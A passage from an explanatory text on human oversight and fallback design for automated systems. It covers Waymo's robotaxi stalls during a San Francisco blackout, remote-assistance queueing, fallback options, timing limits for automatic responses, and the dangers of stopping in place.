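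In a later filing with a California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights had failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled.

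More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but the delays still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo had blocked it. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

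The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new trips but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each request for confirmation was a reasonable precaution by itself, but the plan failed because the requests had a common cause.

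Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, independently of the others. That makes about eight requests a minute, and a team that can answer 17 a minute will almost always keep up. If a third of the cars ask in the same minute, the team gets 276 requests, and the last car waits about 16 minutes. With twice the team, it would still wait about eight. This wait adds to the notification time in the timing condition, so a company that measures its response time on an ordinary day will badly underestimate how long a response takes when many cars ask at once.

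The actual wait can be even longer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. He suspects that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays compound. He adds that the cars could not have received any help if the power failure had taken down all wireless communication.

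It is unclear how many people Waymo had available. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports a total of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or 43 vehicles each if all of them worked at once. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that the company declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles at a public hearing in March 2026. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency services reach a human within 30 seconds. That rule should shorten calls like the dispatcher's, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who answers can move the car.

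Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert treats a surge in case-level triggers as a system-level trigger, and could have warned managers well before 5:55 pm. The company can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power failure, so that cars at dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

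The second change shortens the queue by sending people fewer requests, so it is safe only if the cars handle these junctions well alone. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but the total combines crossings that staff confirmed with those the cars made unaided.

Other AI systems can produce the same kind of surge. If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to 5,000 insulin pumps, they may all raise alerts on the same night, and the doctor on duty at each hospital will have many patients to protect at once.

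### Choosing a fallback

When people can't respond in time, the system needs a *fallback*, something it does without them. Ideally the fallback leads to a *safe state*, in which the system does no further harm. The EU AI Act's *Recital 75* gives as an example mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur, or when it is working outside predetermined boundaries. Stopping is only one of the options:

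| Fallback | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the decision | The benefits office keeps paying until someone has checked | Some people need a decision today |
| Use a simpler backup | An insulin pump returns to preset rates | The backup has the same fault |
| Limit the scope | The promotion system ranks only staff from before the merger | The limit leaves in some affected cases |
| Stop | The police system passes every complaint to officers | Work piles up, or the stop itself does harm |

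Holding a decision is usually best when the current situation is tolerable and a wrong decision is hard to reverse. For someone already receiving benefits, that means continuing to pay. Holding would harm a new applicant who has no money for food, so the office might make new applicants a small provisional payment while they wait.

A backup has to differ from the main system in the part that failed. AESIA's Guide 10 describes a complaint-sorting system that runs in several data centres, so that the service continues if one fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut but not against inaccurate results, because every data centre runs the same model. A short list of fixed rules might be less accurate than the model on a normal day but safer when the model has drifted, provided someone has tested the rules separately.

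Limiting the system's scope preserves more of its benefits than a full stop, but it requires knowing where the problem is. After a merger this is easy, because the company knows which employees are new. If accuracy has fallen and nobody knows why, any limit is a guess. A car can also limit its scope by slowing down, which gives its software and a person more time. At 54 km/h, the car in the first example would have taken 6 seconds to reach the bend instead of 3, and the driver would have had 2 seconds to spare.

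### How long to wait before acting automatically

AESIA recommends in Guide 10 that a system first alert the people responsible. If they do not answer within a time established as safe, the system should shut down automatically. The timing condition gives an upper limit for that wait:

longest wait = time to harm − detection delay − time the fallback takes

In the earlier hospital drill example, the trigger fired 4 minutes after the fault began, and the doctor stopped the pump after 43 minutes. If a real fault could harm the patient within 30 minutes, and switching to preset rates takes 1 minute, the pump can wait at most 25 minutes after the alert before it starts switching. The doctor read the message 27 minutes after the alert, so the pump would already have switched. The hospital should set the wait below 25 minutes, because the estimate of the time to harm may be wrong.

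When the longest wait is zero or less, the system has to act before it asks anyone. The alert is still useful, because somebody has to find the cause and decide when to resume normal operation.

The timer should run on the device so that it still works when the network fails. It should stop only when the person has taken control or chosen a response, not when they press a button to silence the alarm. On Air France 447, a pilot cancelled a caution light after more than 40 seconds. The BEA thinks this may have been a reflex or an attempt to silence a different alarm. A system that treated such a press as a response would cancel its fallback while nobody was dealing with the problem.

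A gradual automatic response does less harm when an alert is false and nobody can dismiss it in time. The pump might first limit the size of each dose, then switch to preset rates if nobody answers. Guide 10 similarly advises providers to design failures that are "graceful" or "benign".

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping an insulin pump can prevent an overdose in the next hour, but leaving it off all night is dangerous because a person with type 1 diabetes needs a continuous supply of insulin. The stopped pump is therefore a safe state only for a limited time, and the provider has to plan what happens when that time runs out.

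For vehicles, the danger can begin immediately. Gioino (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Reuters (2026), the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day. Nobody reported an injury, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped ones.

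Smith argues that engineers should tighten the definition of a "minimal risk condition", the state an automated vehicle is supposed to reach when it cannot continue. If a car pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that still relies on a person as the fallback. A stop at the side of the road usually passes this sensible test, but a stop across a junction or in front of a fire engine does not.

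Stopping where it is can still be the least bad option for a car that has lost its brakes or can no longer detect its surroundings. A car with a milder problem should still be able to reach a safer place to stop. That requires the provider to trigger the fallback early, while the sensors and steering still work, and to give the car a simple way to drive a few hundred metres without relying on the failed part.

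One car that waits at a dark junction delays a few people, but dozens can block a whole district. A provider that tests its fallback on a single car will not discover this. SFMTA has asked California regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly says that, after the cars handled a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that they could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could disrupt the roads, the phone network and remote staff's ability to help all at once, when ambulances most need clear streets.
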